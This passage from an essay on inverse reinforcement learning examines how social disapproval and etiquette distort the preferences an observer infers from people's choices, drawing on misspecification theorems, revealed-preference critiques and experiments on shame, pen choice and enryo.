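The sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify how much she cares about disapproval, when she misjudges it and how her mistakes vary. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay. The effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a realistic planner would have to get such details right. They argue that the sensible explanation is longer, but leave this as a conjecture. They also concede that program length depends on the programming language, and that someone could design a language in which the right answer is a single symbol. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language that would exclude such designs.

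A tie like this does little harm in science. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post that discusses the result, notes that two theories that make identical predictions are equally good for predicting. But an assistant also has to act, and it would bring the guest a plate if it believed the first row and take the plate away if it believed the last.

To choose between the rows, the observer needs beliefs that he cannot derive from observation, about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They infer that people must share some of them, since people often agree about what others want and when they act irrationally. Two would be enough for the guest: that she mostly takes what she likes when nobody will judge her, and that her liking for the food does not depend on who is in the room.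 The first assumption rules out rows two, four and five, and the second rules out the idea that she declines in company for the sake of declining.

Evans and colleagues built an assumption of this kind into a program, which allowed for people overvaluing immediate rewards. Given a simulated person who ended up at a donut shop in two episodes out of three, the program estimated a 0.59 probability that he preferred the vegetarian café, because the donut shop lay on his way and could tempt him. A version without that assumption inferred that he preferred donuts. When the researchers showed 120 people a similar detour to the donut shop, they rated temptation highest among the explanations. An audience term would account for disapproval in the same way, and it would need similar support from evidence other than the recorded choices.

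### How wrong a model of choice can be

Most observers don't start from nothing, as Armstrong and Mindermann's does. They assume the Boltzmann model, which is partly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors are harmless. Let f be the observer's model of how reward functions produce behavior, g the way the person really behaves, and R* her true reward function. With unlimited data the observer settles on a reward function R′ for which

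f(R′) = g(R*)

The model f is robust to g if R′ is equivalent to R* for every R* she might have had. Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The lenient one requires R′ and R* to have the same optimal policies, while the strict one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

They prove that the Boltzmann model meets the lenient standard exactly when people, whatever their reward function, take the best action more often than any other and sometimes take every action. It meets the strict standard only if people follow the Boltzmann model, though their β may differ from the one the observer assumed. The simpler assumption that people always act optimally tolerates no error.

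Eating is the guest's best action by her private values, but she declines 73 percent of the time, so she fails even the lenient standard. If the sanction were only 1, she would accept 73 percent of the time, and the observer would correctly conclude that she likes the food, though he would underestimate how much. But the guarantee has to cover every possible guest, and one with u = 0.5 would still decline more often than not, leading him to conclude that she dislikes the food. Any fixed sanction, however small, therefore breaks the guarantee, although it misleads him about whether a guest likes the food only when her private value lies between 0 and c. Skalse and Abate note that some of their negative results may disappear if the observer can rule out certain reward functions in advance. Here, he would avoid the error if he knew that no guest's u fell in that range.

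The strict standard catches subtler mistakes. Suppose a guest chooses among lamb worth 3, cake worth 2 and bread worth 1.5, and that taking cake looks greedy, which carries a penalty of 1. The observer infers that lamb is worth 3, cake 1 and bread 1.5. He is right that she likes lamb best, but if the lamb runs out, he will bring her bread when she wants cake.

Some sanctions can be left out of the model without changing the inferred ranking of options. If the host's mother disapproves equally of whatever the guest does, every option loses the same amount of value and the choice is unaffected. If disapproval halved the value of every option, the effect would be the same as halving β, and the ranking would not change. But disapproval is rarely this uniform, because norms apply to particular acts, such as accepting too fast or taking the last piece.

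*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the error on a scale from 0 to 1, because a yes-or-no standard treats a slight error like a total one. At 0, two reward functions rank all policies identically, and at 1 they rank them in opposite order. In a later, longer version, Skalse and Abate prove that the Boltzmann model keeps the error below a small number ε exactly when people behave as if someone had changed their reward function by no more than about 2ε times its own size, not counting changes that cannot affect the ranking. An omitted sanction amounts to a change in the reward function, since the guest behaves as if hers were u − c. The observer's error therefore stays small when sanctions are small compared with what she has at stake privately. On this scale, his error is 0.28 for the three dishes and 1, the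 maximum, for the guest who declines her dinner.

Skalse and Abate also prove that no continuous model, including Boltzmann's, is robust to arbitrarily small changes in behavior. They acknowledge that the proof shows a problem only for reward functions very close to zero, which they think people are unlikely to have, so it gives little reason to worry about inferring strong desires. For example, a guest with u = 0.01 and c = 0.02 hardly cares whether she eats. She accepts 49.75 percent of the time instead of 50.25 percent, and this half-point difference reverses what the observer infers.

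The other theorem concerns the dynamics, meaning which states follow which actions. If the observer is even slightly wrong about them, none of the standard models can guarantee an error below 0.5, and at about that level the inferred and true reward functions are nearly unrelated. Being slightly wrong about how much people discount the future has the same effect. The theorem applies to sanctions because an observer who overlooks that accepting leads to disapproval has the dynamics wrong. But it is a worst-case result that allows reward functions of any shape, so it doesn't establish how often an observer of real dinners would be badly wrong.

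Experiments are more encouraging. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared inference using the correct model of simulated people's biases with inference that wrongly assumed Boltzmann choice, and found that the wrong assumption did great harm. But in many cases an observer who knew the type of bias and was wrong only about its strength did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann choice. The same could hold for sanctions. In the guest example, an observer who guesses c = 2 when the truth is 3 will infer u = 1 and predict that she eats when alone 73 percent of the time. This is much closer to the true rate of 88 percent than the 27 percent he would predict with no sanction in his model.

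*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that arbitrarily small errors in the model of how people choose can cause large errors in the inferred reward. It also proves that the reward error grows at most in proportion to the model error if people's behavior meets a mathematical condition called log-concavity. In its experiments, the inferred reward consistently improved as the model came closer to real behavior. Skalse and Abate object that two reward functions can be very close by the proof's measure of distance and still rank policies in opposite orders, and that the proof leaves open whether log-concavity usually holds.

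The objection weakens the theorem more than the experiments. A rough estimate of c seems much better than no estimate when a sanction exists, but it does harm when there is no sanction. Suppose a guest dislikes the food, fears nobody's disapproval and accepts 27 percent of the time, so that her true u is −1. An observer who assumes she faces a sanction of 2 will conclude that she likes the food and keep bringing more.

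### Options that etiquette closes

Some norms not only discourage an act but keep people from considering it. A well-brought-up guest may never consider accepting the first offer of food, any more than she would consider taking food from the host's plate. The observer sees the host hold out a dish and assumes the guest chose between accepting and refusing, when in practice she could only refuse. Steinhardt and Evans warn that an observer who wrongly believes an action is possible may make strange inferences, such as that the person strongly values not taking that action.

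Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied such mistakes systematically in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2020). In their opening example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because she notices no others. A robot that thinks she also considered a cheaper, larger packet concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. Freedman and colleagues sorted the mismatches between the options a person has and those the robot thinks she has. They simulated 24 cases of each kind on small grids with a goal and patches of lava, and measured regret, the reward the robot lost by assuming the wrong set of options.

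Etiquette usually leads the robot to assume that the person can choose from all her real options plus a better one that is in fact closed to her. Regret from this kind of mistake averaged 0.23 and reached 1.6 at worst. When the robot's list also lacked some of her real options, regret averaged 2.1 and reached 24.7. The median regret was zero in every category, so most mistakes didn't change what the robot did, but a few changed it a great deal.

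In the worst cases, the person's choice was the worst item on the robot's list, so the robot learned the opposite of the truth. Freedman and colleagues show that this cannot happen if the robot's list only adds options to the ones the person had, as long as she had at least two, because the list then also includes something she turned down, which is worse than what she chose. But etiquette can leave a guest only one option. If a guest who wants to eat can only decline, and the observer thinks she could have accepted, then declining is the worst option on his list by her private values. With β = 1, each refusal multiplies his odds that eating is worth −2 to her rather than 2 by about 7.4. The odds should not change, because every guest in her position declines, whether or not she wants to eat.

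Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a generous list of options, since that makes the most damaging mistakes rarer. This does not help with manners, because "accept at once" seems to belong on such a list even when the threat of disapproval rules it out. They also note that a robot can easily detect its error when someone does something it thought impossible. But when the robot wrongly treats a closed option as open, it gets no such evidence, because nobody takes that option.

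In the formula, closing an option means making c infinite. An observer can sometimes distinguish a closed option from one with a large but finite c by increasing what the option is worth. If c is 3 and the host offers something worth 6 to the guest, she accepts with probability 0.95. If she never accepts such offers, the option is probably closed.

### When the merged reward is good enough

The merged reward, u − c, may be the right thing to learn when the goal is to predict or imitate behavior. The guest declines 73 percent of the time in company, and a caterer deciding how many plates to prepare for first offers needs only that figure. A robot meant to behave like a polite guest also needs the merged reward, since one that learned only u would take the dish. The merged reward is also easier to learn, because nobody has to record who was listening. Skalse and Abate accept that a reward learned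 for imitation need not match anyone's true intentions so long as it helps to reproduce the behavior, but they wrote mainly about using IRL to find out what people want.

This defense is sound as long as the audience and its standards stay the same, but the data may not show when they will change. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on the hundredth. A model in which this person enjoys boring tasks is right 99 percent of the time, and a model that accounts for the goal can score lower if it has small errors elsewhere. When a shortcut to the goal appears, the first model predicts that the person will keep doing the boring task.

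Audiences pose the same problem. Suppose the observer has records of 100 meals, 99 in company and one alone. He can expect to be right 72.5 percent of the time if he always predicts that the guest will decline, and 73.3 percent if he predicts that she will eat when alone. A developer who keeps only the variables that noticeably improve prediction could easily drop the audience variable, and would then mispredict 88 percent of the meals she has by herself.

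An assistant can also make its own model fail by changing who sees the guest's choice. If it sends the menu to her phone before dinner or leaves a plate in her room, the host is no longer watching, but the assistant will still infer from a merged reward that she doesn't want to eat. The developer could avoid this by including the audience in the features of each state. IRL would then learn a reward of −1 for eating in company and 2 for eating alone, and would predict both choices correctly without separating her desire to eat from her fear of disapproval.

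Accurately predicting the regretful smoker's behavior did not reveal what he valued, and Steinhardt and Evans argue that more varied data may not help. If a smoker would keep smoking even when a universally effective treatment existed, standard IRL would never discover that he does not value smoking, even with unlimited data from imagined circumstances. A guest who believes that someone will always find out if she eats may also refuse the food in every setting the observer can arrange. The merged reward would then predict her behavior correctly in all of them, and an assistant that relied on it would let her go hungry.

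## Whether avoiding disapproval is itself a preference

An economist might say that the observer at the dinner table has made no mistake. He inferred that eating in company was worth −1 to the guest, and she does usually decline. If her good name matters more to her than the food, then she prefers to decline, and he has no business treating the food as her real desire and the disapproval as a distortion. The argument has four steps:

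1. People care about their reputations, as they care about food or money.
2. Their choices reflect everything they care about, in proportion to how much they care.
3. Whatever function best explains their choices is therefore their preference.
4. IRL looks for that function, so when it merges private value and sanction cost into one number, it has found the right thing.

The idea of revealed preference goes back to Paul Samuelson, who proposed in 1938 that economists study what people choose instead of speculating about their minds. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) observes that AI researchers who learn preferences from behavior often take this tradition for granted. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) acknowledges that machines can observe behavior, but finds no clear reason why revealed preferences should have authority over what a machine does, since people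 may harm themselves out of ignorance or addiction. An economist can accept that point and still count it as a preference when a guest declines food to protect her good name, since she may know exactly what she is doing.

### What people pay for their reputations

People plainly care about reputation. In *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Shame and Pride*, Butera, Metcalfe and colleagues (2019) measured how much money people would give up to have their behavior made public or kept private. They invited members of two YMCA branches in North Carolina to join a month-long program in which a donor gave the YMCA $2 for each day a member attended. Some participants, picked at random, would also be put on a list of names, visits and donations, which would be emailed to everyone on it at the end of the month. Before the month began, participants considered eleven possible attendance levels, from no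 visits to 23 or more. For each, they said whether they would want to be on the list and how much of an $8 reward they would give up to get their way. Their answers had a 10 percent chance of counting, which gave them a reason to answer honestly.

Ninety-three percent of participants would pay to be on the list or to stay off it at some level of attendance. On average, they would pay to stay off it if they came rarely and to be on it if they came often. For attendance levels close to what a participant expected, the average ranged from about $4 to stay off the list to about $4 to be on it. For a small group of 31, interest in being listed peaked at around seven visits and then fell steeply. Being listed raised attendance by about 1.2 visits, or 17 percent.

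In three online experiments, participants raised money for the Red Cross by repeatedly pressing two keys. In one round, the researchers would post participants' photos, totals and ranks for the others to see. This raised effort by 13 or 14 percent among 968 people on the recruitment platform Prolific, 384 people from a Berkeley subject pool, and 118 Boston University students in the same course.

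If reputation works like money, the amounts people would pay for each extra bit of publicized effort should predict how much harder they work for actual pay. Butera and colleagues could check this because another round paid participants:

| Sample | Would pay to be seen or hidden | Predicted effect of pay, in points | Actual effect | Average gain or loss from publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 73% | 226 | 186 | Gain |
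| Berkeley | 78% | 216 | 178 | About zero |
| Boston University | 89% | 150 | 118 | Loss |

These rough predictions are 21 to 27 percent too high, though a more formal version found no statistically significant difference. In every sample, publicity left the worst-performing quarter of participants worse off. In Boston, where the students were likely to know each other, not even the best quarter gained. Butera and colleagues also estimated that extending the email to all members of the YMCA association would bring each about 1.75 more visits, but that shame would outweigh pride by an average of $3.41. That figure depends heavily on their model, and some of their alternative assumptions turn the loss into a gain.

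Fries (2023), in *Replication Report*, reran the online analysis from the version that Butera and colleagues published in 2022. He found two minor coding errors. Correcting one raised the estimated effect of publicity in Boston from 104 to 116 points, but neither correction overturned a conclusion. Fries collected no new data, so he confirmed the calculations but could not confirm that people would behave the same way again. He also fitted a separate curve to each participant's answers and found that people within a sample differed considerably in how they valued recognition.

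The economist is therefore right that people care about reputation and even trade it against money. But these participants were paying to be on a list or to stay off it. A member who came nine times instead of eight because of the email did not like exercise any more than before, and an observer who counted only visits would mistake her concern about the email for enjoyment of exercise.

### Fear, agreement and adaptation

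Some reasons for following a norm fit the word "preference" better than others. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), analyzes norm-following as a conditional preference. In her account, a social norm exists in a group if enough members know the rule and prefer to follow it on the condition that they believe enough other people follow it and enough think they should follow it too. They may also expect punishment for breaking the rule, but this isn't essential, because some people accept that others are entitled to expect them to follow it.

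On this view the guest really does prefer to decline, given what she believes about her host and the other guests. If she learned that everyone in this house helps themselves, she would prefer to eat. The economist can accept that she prefers to decline, but a single value of −1 for eating leaves out the conditions. Bicchieri's definition also allows a norm to exist where nobody obeys it. A guest who takes food at once in a city of blunt hosts may still have the conditional preference, and would go back to declining if she thought others did.

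In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran defines preference falsification as misrepresenting what one wants because of perceived social pressure. In his model, someone choosing which view to express in public considers the effect on the group's decision, her reputation, and the satisfaction of speaking her mind. In a large group, one voice hardly affects the decision, so she mainly weighs reputation against self-expression.

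Kuran used this model to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. Suppose each of ten citizens will openly oppose the government once a certain share of the population does so, and their thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 percent. The first citizen protests alone, because 10 percent is not enough to bring in anyone else. If a bad experience lowers the second citizen's threshold to 10 percent, he joins, which brings in the third, then the fourth, until nine of the ten are protesting. Someone watching their public behavior shortly before would have inferred that nine out of ten supported the government.

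The economist can reply that they did prefer silence, given the danger. That is true of what they preferred to do, but an observer can't infer from it which government they preferred to live under. The argument works only if "preference" means the same thing in both cases.

People don't comply with norms only out of fear. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) discusses a story by the philosopher Peter Railton in which a woman named Martha spends the night at her friend Kim's. Martha would like to read Kim's diary and probably wouldn't get caught, but she leaves it alone. In the morning she helps herself to food from Kim's refrigerator without hesitation. Martha has internalized the norm against reading someone else's diary, so she follows it even when nobody could find out. If she also agrees with it,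 the economist is right about her, and her scruple belongs to u in the u − c model. An observer who removed it to find her "real" desire to read the diary would then misunderstand what she values.

A person's wants may also have adapted to what she could get. The standard image is the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides they are sour, which gave the philosopher Jon Elster the title of his book *Sour Grapes* (1983). Suppose a woman has lived for years in a household where the women eat after the men, and she no longer feels hungry when the men sit down to eat. She isn't afraid of anyone at the table, and she may have no opinion about the rule.

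| Why she declines | If nobody could find out | If the custom ended |
|---|---|---|
| She fears disapproval | She eats | She eats |
| She agrees with the norm | She declines | She may go on declining |
| Her wants have adapted | She declines | She declines at first, but may come to want the food |

Observing how she behaves when alone separates fear from the other two motives, but it cannot separate agreement from adaptation. Those two differ in how she came to her view and in what she would want after living with other options for a while. Relatedly, *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* warns that revealed preferences are reliable only for choices people face in real life.

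It is hard to say how much respect an adapted want deserves. Always deferring to it lets the old constraint keep shaping the person's life, but overriding it means claiming to know her mind better than she does. Elster distinguished people who deliberately reshape their desires from people whose desires shift without their noticing, and he was suspicious only of the unnoticed shifts. A record of choices contains no information about how the desires behind them changed, so it can't be used to tell the two apart.

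### The last apple

If choices reflect everything a person cares about, they should be consistent with one another. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, gives a simple case in which they don't seem to be. A basket at the dinner table holds one apple. A guest would like it, but taking the last one is rude, so she takes nothing. If the basket had held two apples, she would have taken one. This violates the usual consistency conditions in economics, under which she may choose an added option, but its presence cannot reverse her ranking of the other two.

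The Boltzmann model has a similar constraint, since the relative odds of two options depend only on their own values. Suppose that an apple is worth 2 to her, the disapproval she gets for taking the last one is worth −3, and β = 1. She takes an apple 27 percent of the time when there is one and 94 percent of the time when there are two. An observer who sees equally many dinners of each kind, and assumes an apple has the same value at all of them, will estimate that value at about 0.08. He concludes that she barely cares for apples, and predicts that she will take one 52 percent of the time when there is one and 68 percent of the time when there are two.

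He can at least see from the poor fit that something is wrong, but he can't tell from it that the cause is manners. In an older example from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, a customer orders chicken when the menu offers chicken and steak, but steak when it also offers frog's legs. The usual explanation is that frog's legs are a sign of a good kitchen, which the customer can trust to cook a steak.

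An economist can reply to Sen that "taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" are different options, and that the guest's choices are consistent once the observer lists them separately. Researchers could do the same in IRL by adding a feature for whether an apple is the last one.

Listing "last apple" as a separate option makes the choices consistent, but the same move can make any choices consistent. If someone tosses a coin and picks tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday, the observer can say that he prefers tea-on-Monday and coffee-on-Tuesday. No choice could then disprove the claim that choices reveal preferences, and the observer couldn't use it to predict what the person will pick on Wednesday. To avoid this, somebody has to decide which differences count. The philosopher John Broome proposed counting two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to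 the other, which requires a view about what is rational. Sen concludes that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's aims, values or norms. The observer lists "last apple" separately because he knows from living among people that taking it is rude. He couldn't have learned from the choices alone which of the many differences between two dinners mattered.

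Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, also describes the guest as first ruling out whatever manners forbid and then taking the best of what remains. For any one basket, an observer can find a ranking that would produce the same choice. But no single ranking of "apple" and "nothing" works for both baskets, even though in Sen's description she likes apples just as much in both cases.

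### Norma's problem

Listing the options separately creates another difficulty, because the longer list includes outcomes that nobody can choose. Sen gives the example of a guest at a garden party who would be delighted if the host steered him to the most comfortable chair, but who won't take it himself. Sitting there at the host's insistence is a different outcome from sitting there by choice. If the host asks whether he would like to be steered there, his answer is itself a choice.

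*Welfare and the Act of Choosing* (Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky, 2024) illustrates this problem with its main example, adapted from Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin. Norma has to divide some money between herself and a friend. She would love to keep it all, but she hates being responsible for leaving her friend with nothing, so she splits it equally. She wishes someone else would make the decision and give her everything. But if a third party offered to do that, she would be responsible for accepting, so she would refuse and split the money equally.

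Bernheim and colleagues write her utility as

U(X, x) = u(x) − [max v(y) − v(x)]

X is the set of outcomes open to her and x is the one she picks. u(x) is what the outcome is worth to her in itself, and v(x) is how virtuous it is. The maximum is taken over every outcome y in X, so the bracket is a penalty for falling short of the most virtuous outcome she could have picked. If only one outcome is possible, the penalty is zero.

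Suppose that keeping everything has u = 4 and v = 0, and that splitting equally has u = 2 and v = 3. When Norma decides, keeping everything gives her 4 − 3 = 1 and splitting gives her 2, so she splits. When somebody else decides, keeping everything gives her 4 and splitting still gives her 2.

The proof that her choices can never reveal this is short. For a given X, the maximum of v(y) is the same number whatever she picks, so it has no influence on her choice. She picks the outcome with the highest u(x) + v(x). Now take any other function u′ and define v′ = u + v − u′. The sum is unchanged, and so is every choice she would make from every set. Norma therefore behaves exactly like someone who feels no guilt and simply likes equal shares:

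| | Norma | Someone who likes equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| u for keeping everything, splitting | 4, 2 | 4, 5 |
| v for keeping everything, splitting | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |
| u + v | 4, 5 | 4, 5 |
| What she chooses | Splitting | Splitting |
| What she would like others to impose | Keeping everything | Splitting |

Watching Norma in private doesn't help. Comparing choices made in company and alone recovers u only if the sanction disappears when the guest is alone, but Norma feels responsible whenever she is the one choosing. The observer could remove that feeling only by taking away her choice, which would also remove the behavior he needs to observe.

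Letting Norma choose which options to have doesn't help either. If she can pick a menu that contains only "keep everything," all the outcomes are still open to her when she picks it, so she still feels responsible. An economist could assume that people have such feelings only when they make the final choice, and not when they choose a menu. Bernheim and colleagues see little psychological basis for this assumption, and they prove that choices alone cannot test it, however many stages the decision has. Any error about u can be offset by changing how the person is assumed to feel about picking from the final menu. That change can be offset by another in how she is assumed to feel about picking the menu itself, and so on up to the topmost menu. She never chose that menu, so the last adjustment affects none of her choices.

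The researchers address this problem by asking people how they feel. They recruited 2,740 participants online, who chose how to divide small sums with a partner in seven games. In one game, a participant could take $2 and give the partner $2, or take $4 and leave the partner nothing. The share who picked the more equitable division ranged from 32 percent, when giving up $2 brought the partner only 50 cents, to 83 percent, when giving up 50 cents brought the partner $2. In other rounds, a computer imposed the same divisions, and the partner would learn that the participant was not responsible. After each decision, participants rated seven feelings, including guilt, pride, happiness and financial satisfaction. The researchers used the choices to estimate how much weight participants gave to each feeling, then converted the result into dollars.

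Participants valued a division more when the computer imposed it than when they had picked it themselves, by an average of $1.03 for the less equitable divisions and $0.37 for the more equitable ones. Even when the computer showed them the alternative, the difference was still $0.76 for the less equitable divisions, but only $0.17, statistically indistinguishable from zero, for the more equitable ones. People's own choices therefore overstated how much they liked equal shares. In six of the seven games, relying on how participants felt as choosers would overstate by more than 10 percent the share who were better off with the more equitable division imposed on them.

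However, few of them may have been like Norma. In the game with $2 each or $4 and nothing, participants valued the equal split at $4.34 on average when they chose it themselves, and higher when the computer imposed it. They valued an imposed $4 at $4, by construction. The average participant would therefore still prefer an imposed equal split to an imposed $4, but by a much smaller margin than the choices suggested.

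Some participants could also take a payment to avoid the game, and their partner would then never hear of the game. Economists have used such exits to price social pressure, assuming that a person who is indifferent between playing and taking $4 values playing at $4. For the same game, this method gave $4.11, while Bernheim and colleagues' method gave $5.01. Participants felt bad about leaving, and having an exit also made the game less pleasant. Bernheim and colleagues, including Taubinsky, who also worked on the study of shame and pride, suggest that that study may have the same weakness, since people may agree to a public comparison out of obligation while wishing nobody had offered it.

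The experiment used stakes of a few dollars, and it assumes that people report their feelings accurately and care only about their own states of mind. Two checks support it. Weights estimated from the games with an exit predicted choices in the games without one, and participants who rated their feelings before choosing gave similar answers. The proof does not depend on the experiment. If people can feel as Norma does, a function that explains every choice she makes may still be wrong about what she would like to receive. Economists therefore cannot infer that a function represents someone's preference because it explains her choices, even if she weighs everything she cares about and never makes a mistake. The inference fails precisely when somebody else chooses for her, so the problem matters for an assistant acting on her behalf.

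### Acting without maximizing

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* that people seldom weigh one thing against another, though both the economist and his critics have assumed that the guest does. In their theory, a person's brain contains something that works like a large language model, and she acts by continuing a pattern. She takes in the situation, recalls whatever seems relevant, and does what a person like her does in that kind of situation.

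In their example, Alice sees an apple and a banana on the table. If she remembers that she is hungry and likes apples, she will probably eat the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she will probably eat the banana. The model never assigns a value to Bob's disapproval. On this account, Sen's guest is not a puzzle, because having one apple in the basket is a different kind of situation from having two, and the guest knows how people behave in each.

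People can also list their options, predict the consequences and pick the best. Leibo and colleagues treat this as a procedure that people learn and use where it is appropriate, much as they learn table manners. They point out that norm-following is usually fast and continues when people are distracted, and that people often enforce norms they cannot justify. They accept that incentives affect behavior, but claim that their theory explains the same facts more simply because nobody has to specify in advance what people value.

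If they are right, the argument for merging u and c loses its basis, since the guest's refusal didn't show what she values most. But the claim to simplicity is hard to accept, because Leibo and colleagues replace a few numbers for what people value with an entire language model that contains a culture's worth of knowledge. Speed and resistance to distraction don't decide the matter either, because a person who once learned which acts bring trouble could later avoid them out of habit. The utility model also passed a test when the prices people put on being seen predicted, to within about a quarter, how hard they would work for pay. The appropriateness theory has no comparable number. Its defenders could answer that pressing keys for cents is a situation where people have learned to calculate, but that kind of answer would fit almost any result.

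The theory seems more plausible for the dinner table than for the experiment. A well-brought-up guest probably doesn't estimate the host's disapproval each time the host offers a dish. But even there, the guest still has wants. In a variant of Railton's story, Martha is in Tokyo for a night and would love to see Kisho, a friend from her student days, but she doesn't call because she can't tell whether a call out of the blue would be polite. Leibo and colleagues themselves describe this as concern for appropriateness overriding a desire. An observer who saw only that she didn't call would conclude that she didn't want to see him.

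## Experiments that change who is watching or what others are thought to believe

An observer who sees the guest both in company and alone can estimate how much she minds the host's disapproval, but ordinary records of behavior seldom include both settings. Experimenters can create the comparison by randomly assigning people to conditions that differ in how others will judge a choice, or in what people believe their judges think. Random assignment makes private values roughly equal across the groups at the start, but the condition may then change what people want as well as the sanction they expect, so a difference in behavior could reflect either or both. Psychologists have run such experiments on face and honor, and economists have run them on mistaken beliefs about what neighbors approve of.

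### Pens and the fear of seeming greedy

Kim and Markus (1999), in *Deviance or uniqueness, harmony or conformity?*, studied whether people come to like what their culture praises. In one of their four studies, researchers offered travelers in airport lounges a choice of five pens as thanks for filling out a short questionnaire. One or two of the pens were one color and the rest were another. *Selecting the special or choosing the common?* (2022), which repeated the study, reports that 74 percent of European Americans and 24 percent of East Asians in the original picked the less common color. Kim and Markus attributed the difference to taste, arguing that Americans associate uniqueness with freedom and have come to like it, while East Asians have come to like conformity, which they associate with harmony.

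Standard IRL would also infer a strong preference for the rare color in Americans and none in East Asians, because it can explain a choice only by the value of the pen.

In *Preferences Versus Strategies as Explanations for Culture-Specific Behavior*, Yamagishi, Hashimoto and Schug (2008) thought the East Asian travelers might have wanted the rare pen just as much. Enryo is the Japanese practice of holding back from something one wants so as not to offend others who may want it too. Someone who takes the only orange pen risks seeming pushy. To test this, the researchers asked Americans and Japanese to imagine choosing from five pens, four of one color and one of another. The first scenario gave no further details. In the second, the participant was the first of five people to choose, and in the third, the last.

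| Scenario | Americans choosing the rare pen | Japanese choosing the rare pen |
|---|---|---|
| No details | 70% | 53% |
| First to choose | 47% | 45% |
| Last to choose | 72% | 71% |

The two countries differ only when the scenario leaves open whether anyone else will want the pen. The log-odds of taking the rare pen are lower when choosing first than when choosing last, by 1.06 among Americans and 1.10 among Japanese, so an observer using the u − c model would estimate nearly the same liking and sanction cost in both countries. Americans and Japanese differ in what they assume when nobody tells them. On the log-odds scale, the Japanese answer to the first scenario lies about 70 percent of the way from choosing last to choosing first, and the American answer only about 9 percent.

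Yamagishi and colleagues call this a default strategy. When it was unclear whether they should hold back, Japanese participants did and Americans took what they wanted. Both groups acted differently once they knew their default was unnecessary or inappropriate. The researchers attribute the difference in defaults to reputation, because a bad one does more harm where people cannot easily replace the friends and partners they lose.

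However, these answers were about imaginary pens. Hashimoto, Li and Yamagishi (2011), in *Beliefs and preferences in cultural agents and cultural game players*, point out that the contrast between the scenarios may have prompted people to think about manners. They add that the last chooser might assume the one odd pen was left over from the popular color, in which case choosing it would be conformity.

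They therefore ran the choice with real pens and 61 Japanese students. Two participants sat at opposite ends of a row, with three of the researchers' assistants between them. The experimenter handed the first participant a cup with one pen in a rare color and four in a common color, and the cup went down the row. One assistant secretly took two pens, so the cup was empty before it reached the second participant. The experimenter gave that participant a fresh cup with the same mix of five pens. The second participant could see that the rare color was not a leftover and that nobody else was waiting.

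Of the 30 students who chose first, 28 took a common pen (93 percent), compared with 16 of the 31 who chose last (52 percent). Someone choosing at random would take a common pen 80 percent of the time.

Let v be the value of the rare color compared with the common one. With β = 1, the Boltzmann model gives

P(rare) = exp(v) / (exp(v) + 4)

An IRL system given data only from first choosers would estimate v ≈ −1.25, a clear dislike of the rare color, while one given data only from last choosers would estimate v ≈ 1.32, a clear liking. The difference, 2.57, is the estimated penalty for taking the rare pen when others are waiting. With so few students, the 95 percent interval is wide, from about 1 to 4, but it excludes zero.

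Whether the students like the rare pen more is less certain, because the formula assumes that a student sees five pens. If she sees two colors instead, the 4 disappears from the formula and the last choosers' v becomes −0.06, which means indifference. The cost stays at 2.57 either way. The experiment is therefore good evidence that holding back depends on the situation, but weaker evidence that Japanese students prefer the rare pen.

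It also leaves open why a first chooser might avoid the rare pen. The same people were in the room for both choices, so the audience hardly changed, but taking the rare pen would deprive others of it in only one case. She may fear looking greedy, or she may sincerely want to leave the others a choice, a preference that belongs to u, like Martha's respect for Kim's diary.

In Hashimoto and colleagues' second study, a receptionist offered pens to 106 residents of Sapporo with no other participants present, and 67 percent took the more common color. Those who did scored higher on a questionnaire about the need for caution with other people (4.69 against 4.09) and on one about feeling watched and criticized (2.42 against 1.97). They did not score higher on seeing themselves as bound up with others, the trait that should go with an internalized taste for conformity. In the first study, among people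 who chose last, those who took the rare pen scored higher on that trait than those who took a common one. These results favor fear of disapproval over considerateness or a taste for conformity as the explanation, but they are correlational, and people answered the questionnaires after choosing.

Hashimoto and colleagues also describe a 2004 experiment in which Japanese participants took a fake intelligence test and then judged whether they had scored above or below their school's average. More than two-thirds said below when simply asked, but more than two-thirds said above when the researchers offered a bonus for a correct answer. A system that learned only from the answers given without a bonus would infer that these students thought poorly of themselves. The bonus probably gave them an acceptable reason to say what they believed.

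Kim and Markus's reading may still be partly right. Two of their other studies used abstract figures to measure how much people liked uniqueness. Liking an unusual figure takes nothing away from anyone, so enryo does not obviously explain those results.

The original gap between cultures has also shrunk. *Selecting the special or choosing the common?* found a correlation of 0.12 between nationality and choice among 729 participants, compared with 0.52 in 1999. An earlier version of the paper reports that 62.5 percent of Americans and 50 percent of Chinese took the uncommon pen. It suggests that mass media may have spread Western values to China. The figures would be the same if seeming pushy now drew less disapproval, and the study could not separate the two explanations because it recorded choices in only one kind of setting.

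### An insult in a hallway

If honor depends on other people's recognition, an insult should matter more when others see it. *Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor* (Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues, 1996) tested this on white male students at the University of Michigan who had grown up in the northern or southern United States. Uskul, Cross and colleagues (2024) credit this line of work with bringing cultures of honor to psychologists' attention.

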